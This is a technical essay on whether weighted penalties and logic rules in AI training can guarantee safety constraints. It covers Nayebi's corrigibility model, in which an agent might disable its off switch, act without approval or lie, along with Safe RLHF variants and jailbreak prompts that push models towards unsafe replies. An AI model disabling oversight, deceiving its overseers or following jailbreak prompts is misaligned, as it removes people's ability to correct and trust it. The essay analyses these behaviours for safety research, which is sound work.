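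With linear penalties, the total *w*₁*y* + *w*₂(1 − *y*) is a straight line, so it is lowest at one end, either *y* = 0 if *w*₁ is larger or *y* = 1 if *w*₂ is larger. Bach and colleagues call this "winner take all". With squared penalties, the total *w*₁*y*² + *w*₂(1 − *y*)² is lowest at *y* = *w*₂/(*w*₁ + *w*₂). For weights of 99 and 1, that is 0.01. Increasing *w*₁ moves the minimum closer to 0, but the minimum stays above 0 as long as *w*₂ is positive.

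The table applies both penalties to the ticket example, in which each ticket adds 2 to the weight in favour of deletion and the consent rule has weight 5.

| Tickets | Degree of Delete, linear | Degree of Delete, squared | Chance of deletion in Markov logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.44 | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 73% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.62 | 95% |

If the system applies a cutoff of 0.5 to the degrees, both penalties lead to the same decisions. The results differ when *y* is a real quantity, such as the fraction of a record's fields that the agent deletes. Under a linear penalty, the agent deletes no fields until the third ticket and all of them afterwards. Under a squared penalty, it deletes 29% of the fields after the first ticket.

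Linear penalties can leave the answer undetermined, even though they might seem safer. Bach and colleagues give an example with two mutually exclusive options, whose degrees can add up to at most 1. The evidence supports the first to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.6. Suppose the first is "ask the owner" and the second is "delete". With linear penalties of equal weight, every split that gives "ask" between 0.4 and 0.9 and "delete" the remainder has the same total penalty of 0.5. One solver might return 0.9 for "ask", while another might return 0.4 for "ask" and 0.6 for "delete", which would result in a deletion after the cut. Squared penalties have a single solution, 0.65 for "ask" and 0.35 for "delete". An outsider who knows the rules and weights can therefore predict the decision under squared penalties, but under linear penalties would also need to know which solver was used.

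### Three quarters of the total weight

PSL has a theoretical guarantee for turning degrees of truth into true-or-false answers. It comes from work on MAX SAT, the NP-hard problem of finding the true-or-false assignment that satisfies rules with the greatest total weight. As Bach and colleagues explain, Goemans and Williamson showed in 1994 that a solver can get close to the best assignment by first finding the best degrees of truth, as PSL does with linear penalties, and then making each statement of degree *y* true with probability *y*/2 + 1/4. On average, the satisfied rules have at least three quarters of the greatest total weight that any assignment can reach.

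With this formula, even a statement with degree 0 becomes true a quarter of the time. If the search completely satisfies the rule "do not delete record 17" by giving the deletion degree 0, the random step still deletes the record with probability 25%, however large the rule's weight is. Using the degree itself as the probability would avoid this, but it would lower the guarantee for the total from 75% to about 63%, because rules with many parts would fail more often. With the original formula, every rule that the search satisfies completely holds with probability at least 75%, which is far too low for a safety rule.

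A second procedure removes the randomness by taking the statements one at a time and giving each the value that leads to the higher expected total. It would therefore not delete record 17 unless doing so helped satisfy another rule. The result still reaches at least three quarters of the best possible total, but the guarantee does not restrict which rules make up the missing quarter. Suppose rules with a total weight of 100 can all hold together. An assignment that satisfies 75 of that weight meets the guarantee, even if it breaks five safety rules of weight 5 each. The guarantee would protect a single rule only if that rule had more than a quarter of the total weight. When rules conflict, even the best assignment may break the safety rule, as in the example with three tickets.

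### When a finite weight acts as a hard rule

A rule with a finite weight works like a hard rule if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the most the agent could gain by doing so. If the ticket system allows at most three open tickets for each record, the task rule can contribute at most 6, so a consent rule of weight 7 always outweighs it. An outsider can check this from the two weights and the ticket limit. However, the guarantee holds only for a system that picks the state with the lowest penalty. With three open tickets, a system that samples would still delete the record 27% of the time.

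When violations can vary in size, the penalty must at least match the gain from the first small step over the limit. In the earlier example of an output capped at 4, a linear penalty needed a weight of at least 2 because moving slightly past the cap reduces the squared error at a rate of 2 per unit. Mathematicians call a penalty "exact" if it cancels the whole gain. A squared penalty cannot do this because it barely increases just past the limit.

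Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses similar reasoning for corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. The simplest version is a game with one round. The agent can wait for a person's approval, act at once and disable the off switch, or switch itself off. Its score is a weighted sum of five parts, with weights α₁ to α₅:

- deference, which is 1 if the agent waits and −1 if it does not;
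- access to the off switch, which is 0 if the agent preserves it and as low as −1 if not;
- truthfulness, which is 1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise;
- low impact, which is 0 or a penalty of up to 1 for side effects;
- success at the task, which lies between −*B* and *B*.

Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits if α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅. In the proof, an agent that waits scores at least α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − *B*α₅, and one that doesn't wait scores at most −α₁ + α₃ + *B*α₅. The first bound is greater than the second exactly when the condition holds. A similar condition ensures that the agent never gains by lying.

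The last condition, α₄ > 2*B*α₅/*c*, puts low impact ahead of the task, where *c* is the smallest side-effect penalty above zero. If *B* and α₅ are both 1, α₄ has to exceed 20 when *c* is 0.1 and 2,000 when *c* is 0.001. If side effects could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would meet this condition. The bound *B* has the same role as the limit on open tickets, because the task's part of the score cannot exceed *B*α₅ however many people ask for something.

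In practice, an agent has to learn these scores and will plan imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure, such as acting without approval or lying, is then at most *C*ε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned score. *C* gets smaller as the weights rise further above their minimum values. For example, weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 meet all the conditions when *B* is 1 and *c* is 0.1, and give a *C* of about 0.53. To guarantee a failure probability below 1%, ε then has to be below 0.019, on a scale where the highest possible score is 151.

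This requirement is hard to check because the bound on the score's error must hold for every possible course of events, including those absent from training. The condition in the paper's abstract, a small mean-squared error, is weaker because the average can be low even when errors in rare cases are large.

An agent that acts over many steps faces the problem of accumulating weights again, because breaking a rule now may bring rewards at every later step. Nayebi multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. All later steps together then count γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the present one, or 99 times as much for γ = 0.99.

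Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 at best, and proposes limiting the size of rewards when γ is higher. The theorem's conditions are stricter, requiring every safety margin to exceed 2*S*γ/(1 − γ), where *S* is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅. Since α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, *S* is greater than 4α₄. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, so γ/(1 − γ) has to be below 1/8 and γ below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one, which makes the agent too short-sighted for a long task. Without a limit on rewards, the theorem does not apply to an agent with a higher γ, though such an agent may still be safe.

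### A fixed penalty for harmful replies

Developers of language models use weighted penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a cost model that scores how harmful a reply is, and requires the average cost to be at most a limit *d*. The language model is trained to maximise the average of reward − λ(cost − *d*). The training procedure adjusts the weight λ, so nobody knows in advance what it will be.

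Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed and penalise only the excess over the limit. Their method maximises

*J*ᵣ − λ max(*J*꜀ − *d*, 0)

where *J*ᵣ is the average reward and *J*꜀ the average cost. They state the following theorem. Suppose no reward exceeds *R*_max in absolute value and λ is at least *R*_max/ε. Then the best solution has an average cost of at most *d* + ε, and its average reward is at least as high as that of the best model within the limit. For example, if rewards lie between −10 and 10 and the developer accepts an excess of 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000.

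That constant is too small by a factor of two, though the rest of the theorem is correct. The proof assumes that the best model within the limit has an average reward of at least 0, but the theorem allows negative rewards. Suppose a model can choose between a reply with reward −*R*_max whose cost is exactly at the limit, and a reply with reward *R*_max whose cost is 1.5ε above it. With λ = *R*_max/ε, the second reply has a penalty of 1.5*R*_max and a score of −0.5*R*_max, which is higher than −*R*_max, so the best solution exceeds the limit by more than ε. Because average rewards can differ by as much as 2*R*_max, λ must be at least 2*R*_max/ε, which is 2,000 in the example.

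A finite λ can even remove the excess completely, in which case the penalty is called exact. Suppose one model stays below the limit by *s* on average and another exceeds it by *e*. Mixing their replies brings the average cost back to the limit if the first model supplies a share of *e*/(*e* + *s*), which is less than *e*/*s*. Compared with the second model, the mixture loses less than 2*R*_max*e*/*s* in reward and avoids a penalty of λ*e*. If λ is at least 2*R*_max/*s*, the mixture scores better, so the best solution cannot exceed the limit. For *s* = 0.05 and *R*_max = 10, a λ of 400 is enough.

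These results concern the best solution to the training problem, which training a large network may not find. Pandit and colleagues point out that their method enforces safety on average, not for each reply, so some replies can be very harmful even when the average is within the limit. They also say they use a moderate λ and no information about *R*_max. One of their experiments used λ = 30, for which the corrected theorem limits the excess to *R*_max/15. The cost model's scores lie between 0 and 1, so this limit would rule nothing out if *R*_max were 15 or more. The theorem also leaves out a term in their training objective that keeps the model close to its starting point.

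In that experiment, a fixed λ of 30 kept all the replies in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts, designed to get around a model's safety training, remained unsafe. Pandit and colleagues also tried 120 new jailbreak prompts on their final model, which gave 106 safe replies, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF.

The method probably does make replies safer, but this comparison gives little evidence of what the penalty itself does. The comparison relied on the same cost model that had guided the training. In another test, that cost model classified 898 of the new model's replies as safe, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. The method also differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

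They also apply the penalty when the finished model is in use. The system generates several replies to a prompt, ten in their experiments, and picks the one with the highest reward after the penalty. This comes closer to a checkable guarantee, because a program can compare ten scores exactly and the result holds for each reply. With λ at 2*R*_max/ε or more, the chosen reply exceeds the limit by at most ε whenever at least one of the ten is within it. (The paper again gives half that constant.) But a program could instead discard every reply above the limit and choose the best of the rest, which would allow no excess and require no weight.

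### Weights learned from data

Pandit and colleagues chose λ by trying several values. Other systems learn the weights from data, as Chen and colleagues' filter for AI agents does. Bach and colleagues say such learning aims to find weights that lead to accurate predictions. A learned weight reflects what happened in the data, which may differ from what a safety policy requires.

The Markov logic model with a single rule shows the difference. Developers often choose the weight that makes the data most probable. Suppose the data come from clerks who deleted 5% of the records whose owners had refused. The best-fitting weight is then the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9, and the model will also delete 5% of such records. If the clerks never broke the rule, the best-fitting weight is infinite, however many refusals the data contain. Developers usually add a term that keeps weights finite,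 and the learned value then depends on that term and the amount of data as well as the clerks' behaviour.

Training data also cannot determine the separate weights of two rules that always apply to the same records. Suppose that in the training data, every owner who refused has an open account and every owner who consented has closed theirs. The consent rule and the rule "do not delete the records of open accounts" then apply to exactly the same records, and only the sum of their weights affects how well the model fits. The algorithm could give the consent rule 5 and the account rule 0, or the other way round. With the second choice, the model would not protect an owner who refuses and later closes the account. A reader who sees the consent rule's weight of 0 might also conclude that consent had not mattered to the clerks, which the data do not show.

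A developer can set the weight of a safety rule by hand and let the algorithm learn only the others. The safety rule then keeps priority only if its weight is greater than the sum of the learned weights, each multiplied by the number of cases in which its rule can oppose the safety rule. Someone has to check this sum again after each round of training and whenever the database grows.

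## Posterior regularisation: rules that hold on average

The argument for checkability also assumes that a rule constrains the model people use. Posterior regularisation, a method for adding rules to a probability model, is a good test of this assumption because it involves two models. One is a distribution adjusted to fit the rules, and a reader can prove definite statements about it. The other, which developers often deploy, is a network that learns from the adjusted distribution.

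### The closest distribution that meets a condition

Ganchev, Graça and colleagues developed the method in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (2010) for models that learn mostly from unlabelled data. Their running example is a program that labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. With few labelled examples, such a program can find patterns that fit the text but have little to do with grammar. They guide it with the rule that every sentence has at least one verb, stated as a condition on averages.

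Let *p* be the model's distribution over outputs *y*, and let φ(*y*) count whatever the rule limits. The method looks at every distribution *q* for which the average of φ is at most some bound *b*. From these it picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from *p*:

KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every output, and it grows as they move apart. The solution is

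*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) e^(−*w*φ(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and *w* is the smallest nonnegative number that brings the average down to *b*.

The records agent originally gives "delete" a probability of 0.67, "ask the owner" 0.24 and "leave alone" 0.09. Suppose the owner has not consented, φ is 1 for deletion and 0 otherwise, and *b* is 0.01. The method then lowers "delete" to 0.01 and raises "ask the owner" to 0.72 and "leave alone" to 0.27, with *w* at about 5.3. "Ask the owner" is still 2.7 times as likely as "leave alone", because the method changes the probabilities only as much as the rule requires.

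A condition on an average permits individual violations. A program that finds two verbs in a sentence half the time and none the other half meets the condition of one verb on average. Ganchev and colleagues note that a labelling without any verb may keep a positive probability. They chose averages to save computation. Their model picks each label using only the neighbouring one, whereas under a strict rule each choice would also depend on whether a verb occurs anywhere else in the sentence.

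### Deriving the rule-adjusted network

Sometimes no distribution meets all the conditions. Ganchev and colleagues therefore describe a version that penalises violations instead of limiting them, and Hu and colleagues use this form to combine neural networks with logic rules. Let *r*(*y*) be the rule's degree of truth for output *y*, and E_q[*r*] its average under *q*, which would ideally be 1. Hu and colleagues multiply the shortfall, 1 − E_q[*r*], by a confidence λ, allow the result to be as large as ξ, and add a penalty of *C* per unit of ξ. The task is to minimise KL(*q*‖*p*) + *C*ξ, subject to λ(1 − E_q[*r*]) ≤ ξ.

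1. Since ξ has a price, the best choice is the smallest value allowed, λ(1 − E_q[*r*]). The quantity to minimise becomes Σ *q*(*y*) ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) + *C*λ Σ *q*(*y*)(1 − *r*(*y*)).
2. The probabilities must add up to 1. To enforce this, add the term α(Σ *q*(*y*) − 1), where α is a number to be found later (a Lagrange multiplier).
3. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each *q*(*y*) is zero: ln *q*(*y*) + 1 − ln *p*(*y*) + *C*λ(1 − *r*(*y*)) + α = 0.
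4. Solving for *q*(*y*) gives *p*(*y*) e^(−*C*λ(1 − *r*(*y*))) times e^(−1−α). The last factor is the same for every output, so it only scales the total to 1.

The result is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) exp(−*C*λ(1 − *r*(*y*)))

where ∝ means "proportional to". KL divergence is strictly convex in *q*, so this is the only minimum. With several rules, the exponents add up.

This has the same form as the earlier solution, with a total weight of *w* = *C*λ. With a penalty, the developer sets the weight and has to accept whatever violation rate results, whereas with a limit, the developer sets the violation rate and calculates the weight from it.

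### What a weight does to the odds

For a true-or-false rule, *r* is 1 for outputs that obey it and 0 for those that break it. The formula multiplies the probability of every violating output by e^(−*w*) before rescaling. The odds of a violation, meaning its probability divided by the probability of compliance, therefore fall by a factor of e^*w*. This holds exactly for every input, including untested ones, and anyone who can compute *p* and evaluate the rule can confirm it.

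However, it limits the odds of a violation only relative to their starting value. A weight of 5 divides the odds by about 148, so they can still be high on inputs where they started very high.

| Chance of a violation under *p* | Under *q*, *w* = 5 | Under *q*, *w* = 10 | Weight for a chance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17% | 0.0011% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.0045% | 6.9 |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% | 13.8 |
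| 99.9999% | 99.985% | 98% | 20.7 |

To bring a violation probability of *p*₀ down to a target δ, the weight has to be at least

ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + ln((1 − δ)/δ)

The first term depends on the input and the second only on the target, so a weight that works for every input has to be large enough for the one with the worst starting odds. A developer usually doesn't know which input that is, and an attacker will look for it.

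Inputs with bad starting odds can also account for most of the violations. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests concerning records whose owners have not consented. It would delete the record with probability 1% on 990 of them, and with probability 99.9% on the other ten, which are strangely worded. On average, it would make about 20 wrongful deletions. A weight of 5 divides the odds of deletion by 148 on every request, but this only reduces the average to about 9, nearly all from the ten strangely worded requests.

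Capping the network's raw scores gives an absolute limit. If the scores always lie between −5 and 5 and deletion is one of three options, the odds of deletion are at most e^10/2, or about 11,000 to 1. A weight just over 16.2 then keeps the chance of deletion below 1 in 1,000 on every input, and an outsider can check the cap in the code. The cap is less useful for a language model that writes long replies, because each reply involves hundreds of such choices and the largest possible odds multiply with each one.

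The scoring of the rule also affects how far the odds fall. Hu and colleagues set *C* to 6 and λ to 1 for their rule about "A but B" sentences. Because that rule scores a complete violation at 0.5, the odds fall by a factor of e^3, or about 20. If the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1, the factor would be e^6, or about 403.

The calculation also requires a sum over all possible outputs. This is easy for three actions, and Hu and colleagues have an efficient exact method for rules that link neighbouring words. For a rule that links items across a list, they approximate *q* by repeated random sampling. The exact statement about odds then no longer applies to the system's actual behaviour, so someone has to measure how often the system violates the rule.

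### Averages over many cases

Ganchev and colleagues define their conditions over a whole collection of texts, so a single average can cover thousands of cases. Suppose a developer requires that the agent delete at most 1% of the 1,000 records in the example above. The closest distribution that meets this condition applies the same weight, about 3.5, to every request. The chance of deletion falls from 1% to 0.03% on the 990 ordinary requests and from 99.9% to 97% on the ten odd ones. The expected number of wrongful deletions is then exactly ten, which meets the requirement, but 9.7 of those are of records belonging to the same ten owners.

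The method concentrates violations in this way because it minimises divergence. Lowering the probability of one near-certain deletion from 99.9% to 1% adds 6.8 to the divergence. Removing the 1% chance of deletion from 99 ordinary requests prevents as many violations on average and adds only about 1. If the developer instead sets a limit of 1% for each request, the ordinary requests need no weight and the odd ones need a weight of 11.5.

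The same problem occurs in training language models. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it "safety compensation". Safe RLHF and similar methods limit the average of a cost that is negative for safe replies and positive for unsafe ones. In their example, a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second reply is unsafe. Negative costs make the problem worse than in the records example, because an especially harmless reply can offset a harmful one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average condition.

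Peng and colleagues fix this by replacing every negative cost with zero before taking the average. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the unsafe reply now incurs a penalty. Pandit and colleagues instead take the average first and then replace a negative result with zero, which gives a penalty of 0 for the same two replies. They defend this order by arguing that a condition on every reply would be brittle, because training would focus on the worst possible one.

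Peng and colleagues tested the remedy on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average condition did not make the model safer, but training with their version reduced the number of unsafe replies. They prove that their version is equivalent to a strict condition on every reply if the weight can grow without limit. With a finite weight, some unsafe replies can remain, but safe ones no longer cancel them out.

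*Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training Llama2-7b to refuse unsafe requests. A fixed penalty, equal for safe and unsafe prompts, discouraged refusals of safe prompts too strongly and encouraged refusals of unsafe ones too weakly. A condition on the average raised the probability of refusing unsafe prompts, but that probability varied more between prompts. In a comparison on preferred and rejected replies, separate conditions for each example gave probabilities that varied less than with either alternative.

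### Teacher and student

Everything proved so far concerns *q*. Hu and colleagues call *q* the teacher and the network *p* the student, and train the student with the loss

(1 − π) × (error on the true labels) + π × (error against the teacher's probabilities)

where π sets how much imitation counts. In their work on sentiment, π starts near 0 and passes one half after 14 rounds of training. After each update to the student, they build a new teacher from it with the formula above. This transfer of one model's predictions into another is known as distillation.

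In use, the teacher has to evaluate the rules on every input, while the student is faster and also works where the rules can't be evaluated. Ganchev and colleagues use the adjusted distribution for predictions in two of their four applications and the original model in the other two. One application that uses the original model analyses the grammar of a foreign language, and its conditions come from English translations that are unavailable when the program is in use. Similarly, a records agent without access to the consent field couldn't evaluate a rule that depends on it.

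The student can break a rule far more often than the teacher even if training works perfectly. Suppose the labels come from clerks who deleted 5% of records against the owner's wishes, π stays at one half and the consent rule has weight 5. The loss is lowest when the student's probability of a wrongful deletion is halfway between the clerks' 5% and the teacher's probability. Since the teacher depends on the student, the student's probability settles at about 2.5% and the teacher's at about 0.02%. More data or a larger network would not close this gap, because the loss itself causes it.

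Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the difference between the two models' probabilities for any event, under *p* and *q*, to at most √(KL(*q*‖*p*)/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore permits a difference of 0.1. This is close to the best possible limit, since probabilities of 45% and 55% have a divergence of 0.02. A direct calculation gives a tighter limit when the teacher rarely breaks the rule. If the teacher's violation probability is 0.17%, a divergence of 0.02 still allows the student's to reach about 2.6%, 15 times as much. The divergence would have to be below 0.000002 for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points.

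Using either limit requires knowing the divergence on the input in question. Training reduces it on the training examples, and a test can estimate its average over similar inputs, but neither gives its value on a new request. Ganchev and colleagues acknowledge that the learned model may not satisfy the conditions on unseen data, but find that it usually comes fairly close if it has enough capacity. A developer could compute the divergence for each new request, but would have to compute the teacher's probabilities to do so, and the system could then use those directly.

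### What the experiments found

Hu and colleagues tested both models on two tasks. The first was classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with the "A but B" rule. The second was finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They scored the second task by F1, which combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of actual names that the system finds.

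*Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) repeated the sentiment experiment with the original code and averaged the results over 100 runs with different random starting points. Averaging matters because the dataset is small. In a related test, the plain network's accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% depending only on the starting point.

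| Task | Plain network | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy (Hu and colleagues) | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Sentiment, mean accuracy over 100 runs (Krishna and colleagues) | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| "A but B" sentences only, same runs | 80.3 | 82.2 | 89.1 |
| Names, F1 (Hu and colleagues) | 89.55 | 89.93 | 91.18 |

In the original sentiment results, the student has most of the teacher's advantage over the plain network. In the averaged results, it has less than a third overall and about a fifth on the sentences the rule covers. Krishna and colleagues applied the formula once to a plain network trained without a teacher. That network reached 89.6% on "A but B" sentences, slightly more than the teacher in the table, so distillation contributed nothing to the final result.

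They also measured the divergence KL(*q*‖*p*) on "A but B" sentences and found an average of 0.27 for the plain network and 0.26 for the student. By Pinsker's inequality, an average of 0.26 allows an average difference of up to 36 percentage points between student and teacher, which is far too much for a safety claim. A network with better word representations, from the language model ELMo, had a divergence of 0.13 without any training on the rule.

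The rules for labelling names are the closest to safety rules, because some of them were hard. For example, a word inside an organisation's name cannot directly follow the first word of a person's name. Hu and colleagues gave these rules infinite confidence, so the teacher assigns violations a probability of zero. With only these rules, the teacher gained 1.56 points over the plain network and the student gained 0.25. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules linking neighbouring words, while the student labels each word largely on its own. *LogicMP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later applied similar rules in a layer at the network's output that stays in place when the network is in use. It reached 91.42 with the full set of rules.

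All these figures measure agreement with human labels, not compliance with a rule, and a teacher applies its rule even where the rule is wrong. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each "A but B" sentence and found that the formula helped less on sentences where the raters agreed more, and lowered accuracy on the clearest sentences.

### The same formula in language models

RLHF usually includes a term that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If π_ref is the starting model and *R*(*y*) the reward for a reply, training tries to find the distribution π that maximises

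E_π[*R*(*y*)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, showed that this is the same problem as posterior regularisation. The reward takes the place of the rule's score, the starting model takes the place of *p*, and 1/β takes the place of the weight. The solution therefore has the form derived above:

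π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

The results about odds also apply here. Suppose β is 0.1 and an unsafe reply loses 1 point of reward. Its odds compared with an equally helpful safe reply fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. But if the unsafe reply earns 0.8 points more for helpfulness, the factor is only e^2, or about 7. The starting odds still matter, so if a jailbreak prompt makes the starting model almost certain to comply, even the ideal solution can be unsafe.

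The gap between teacher and student also appears in language model training. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, describes training as two steps: the reward and the starting model define the target π*, and the network then approximates it as well as its parameters allow. Fan cautions that practical algorithms optimise substitutes for the stated objective and need not reach the target. A property proved for π* therefore need not hold for the deployed language model, just as a property proved for the teacher need not hold for the student.

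### From whole answers to single steps

A developer could avoid this gap by drawing replies from the target distribution itself. This is impractical for whole replies, because *Z* is a sum over every possible reply. A language model produces text one fragment, or token, at a time, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) explains how several recent methods avoid this problem. The original condition requires a reply to be safe with probability at least *c*, averaged over all prompts and replies. The methods replace it with a condition on each token. Let *V* be the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the unmodified model continues from the text so far. At every step, the average of *V* over the possible next tokens must be at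 least *c*. The closest distribution that meets this condition multiplies each token's probability by e^(λ*V*) and rescales, which now requires a sum over only one vocabulary. The weight λ is zero where the model already meets the condition, and elsewhere it is just large enough to meet it.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that the condition on each step implies the original one. At the last step, *V* is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, so from any text the system can reach just before the end, the reply will be safe with probability at least *c*. Averaging over those texts gives the same lower bound for the whole reply. The argument applies to each prompt separately, so safe replies to some prompts can no longer compensate for unsafe replies to others. But up to a fraction 1 − *c* of the replies to any single prompt may still be unsafe.

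The condition can also be impossible to meet. Reweighting cannot raise the average of *V* above its value for the best available token. If a reply has already revealed a password, *V* is zero for every continuation, so no weight can raise the average.

Einbinder and colleagues propose a stricter rule that excludes every token whose *V* is below *c* and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. They prove that if at least one token always qualifies, the chance of a safe reply stays at or above *c* throughout the text. This is a hard rule about a probability, so it still permits some unsafe replies.

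The proofs assume that the system knows *V*, but in practice a small classifier estimates it from the language model's internal activations. If no candidate token passes the test, the system uses the one with the highest estimate. In tests on three sets of prompts, the unmodified model gave harmless replies 76% to 86% of the time. A method that reweights tokens with a fixed λ reached 80% to 91%, and the stricter rule reached about 93%. The language model that judged these replies also labelled the classifier's training data, which may inflate both methods' scores. Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical guarantee on held-out data. This guarantee limits how often the system interferes with replies that would have been safe, but it does not limit how often an unsafe reply gets through.

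## Training on a rule and proving that it holds

A developer can translate the rule directly into a loss instead of training a network to imitate a rule-adjusted distribution. Neither method guarantees that the trained network obeys the rule, but a separate program called a verifier can sometimes prove that it does for every input in a stated set.

### Turning a rule into a loss

Training improves a network by following the slope of the loss, but a result that is only "kept" or "broken" has no slope. A differentiable logic replaces each part of a rule with arithmetic that has one. The developer multiplies the resulting logical loss by the rule's weight and adds it to the prediction loss. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan write this weight as λ in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*.

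One such logic is DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, set out its definitions beside those of five other logics. In the original version, 0 means true and larger numbers mean a worse violation:

- *a* ≤ *b* becomes max(*a* − *b*, 0)
- "and" adds the losses of its parts
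- "or" multiplies them

DL2 has no operator for "not", so the developer rewrites "not (*a* ≤ *b*)" as "*b* < *a*".

Suppose the records agent takes the action with the highest score and chooses the safer one in a tie. When the consent field is empty, the rule is "delete scores no higher than ask, or no higher than leave alone". With the scores from the first section (2 for "delete", 1 for "ask the owner" and 0 for "leave alone"), the two comparisons have losses of 1 and 2, which multiply to give the rule a loss of 2. Once training has lowered the score for "delete" to 1, the first comparison has a loss of 0, and so does the rule.

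A fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth instead of raw scores. The agent's probability of deletion is 0.67 and the degree of Consent is 0, so the distance to satisfaction under the Łukasiewicz operators is 0.67. The developer uses that distance as the loss.

### When a low loss means that the rule holds

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties that a logical loss should have. A loss is sound if a low value guarantees that the network satisfies the rule, and complete if every network that satisfies the rule has a low loss.

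The fuzzy loss for the records agent has each property, but at different thresholds. If "delete" has a probability of 0.34 and the other two actions have 0.33 each, the agent deletes the record at a loss of 0.34. But the agent asks the owner at a loss of 0.49 if "delete" has a probability of 0.49, "ask" has 0.50 and the third action has 0.01. A loss below 1/3 guarantees that the agent won't delete, because the most probable of three actions has a probability of at least 1/3. However, many agents that obey the rule would fail this test. For the earlier rule about personal data, no threshold is sound, because a complete violation had a distance of 0.

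DL2's loss is 0 if and only if the rule holds, so DL2 is sound and complete only at that value. Capucci and colleagues object that a loss is never exactly 0 in practice, which is too strong for a single comparison, because its loss becomes exactly 0 as soon as the scores are in the right order. But training minimises an average over thousands of examples, and we can't tell from a small positive average which of them break the rule.

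In quantitative linear logic (QLL), the loss can take any value from minus to plus infinity, and the boundary between true and false moves to 0, the middle of the scale (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*). The loss for the comparison "delete ≤ ask" is the score for "delete" minus the score for "ask", so it is negative when the rule holds by some margin. In the hard version of the logic, "and" takes the larger of two losses and "or" takes the smaller. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a rule holds exactly when its hard loss is 0 or less, so this version is sound and complete.

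Training uses a softer version, because the larger of two numbers has a slope for only one of them and the other part of the rule would get no correction. For losses *a* and *b*, the soft operators are

- *a* and *b* = (1/*p*) ln(e^(*pa*) + e^(*pb*))
- *a* or *b* = −(1/*p*) ln(e^(−*pa*) + e^(−*pb*))

where *p* sets the hardness, and both approach the hard versions as *p* grows. The soft "or" can be slightly too generous. If "delete" outscores both alternatives by 0.1 and *p* is 5, the soft loss is 0.1 − (ln 2)/5, or about −0.04. The training loss is on the "true" side of 0 although the agent deletes the record.

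For an "or" with *n* parts, the error is at most (ln *n*)/*p*, which is 0.14 in this case, so a soft loss below −0.14 would show that the rule holds for that input. Flinkow and colleagues say they do not prove a general bound connecting the loss to the hard rule. Someone who wants certainty about one input can compute the hard version instead.

| Logic | What a low loss at one input guarantees |
|---|---|
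| Łukasiewicz | For some rules, nothing, even at a loss of 0 |
| DL2 | The rule holds if the loss is exactly 0 |
| QLL, hard version | The rule holds if the loss is 0 or less |
| QLL, training version | The rule holds if the loss is below 0 by a margin that depends on the rule and on *p* |

Capucci and colleagues also interpret losses above 0. In their proof system, each proof has a numerical strength, and they prove that e^(−loss) equals the greatest strength of any proof that the network satisfies the rule at a given input. A loss of 0 corresponds to a strength of 1, and a loss of 0.1 to about 0.90. Lowering the loss therefore counts as progress towards the rule, but with the hard operators a strength of 0.90 still means that the network breaks it.

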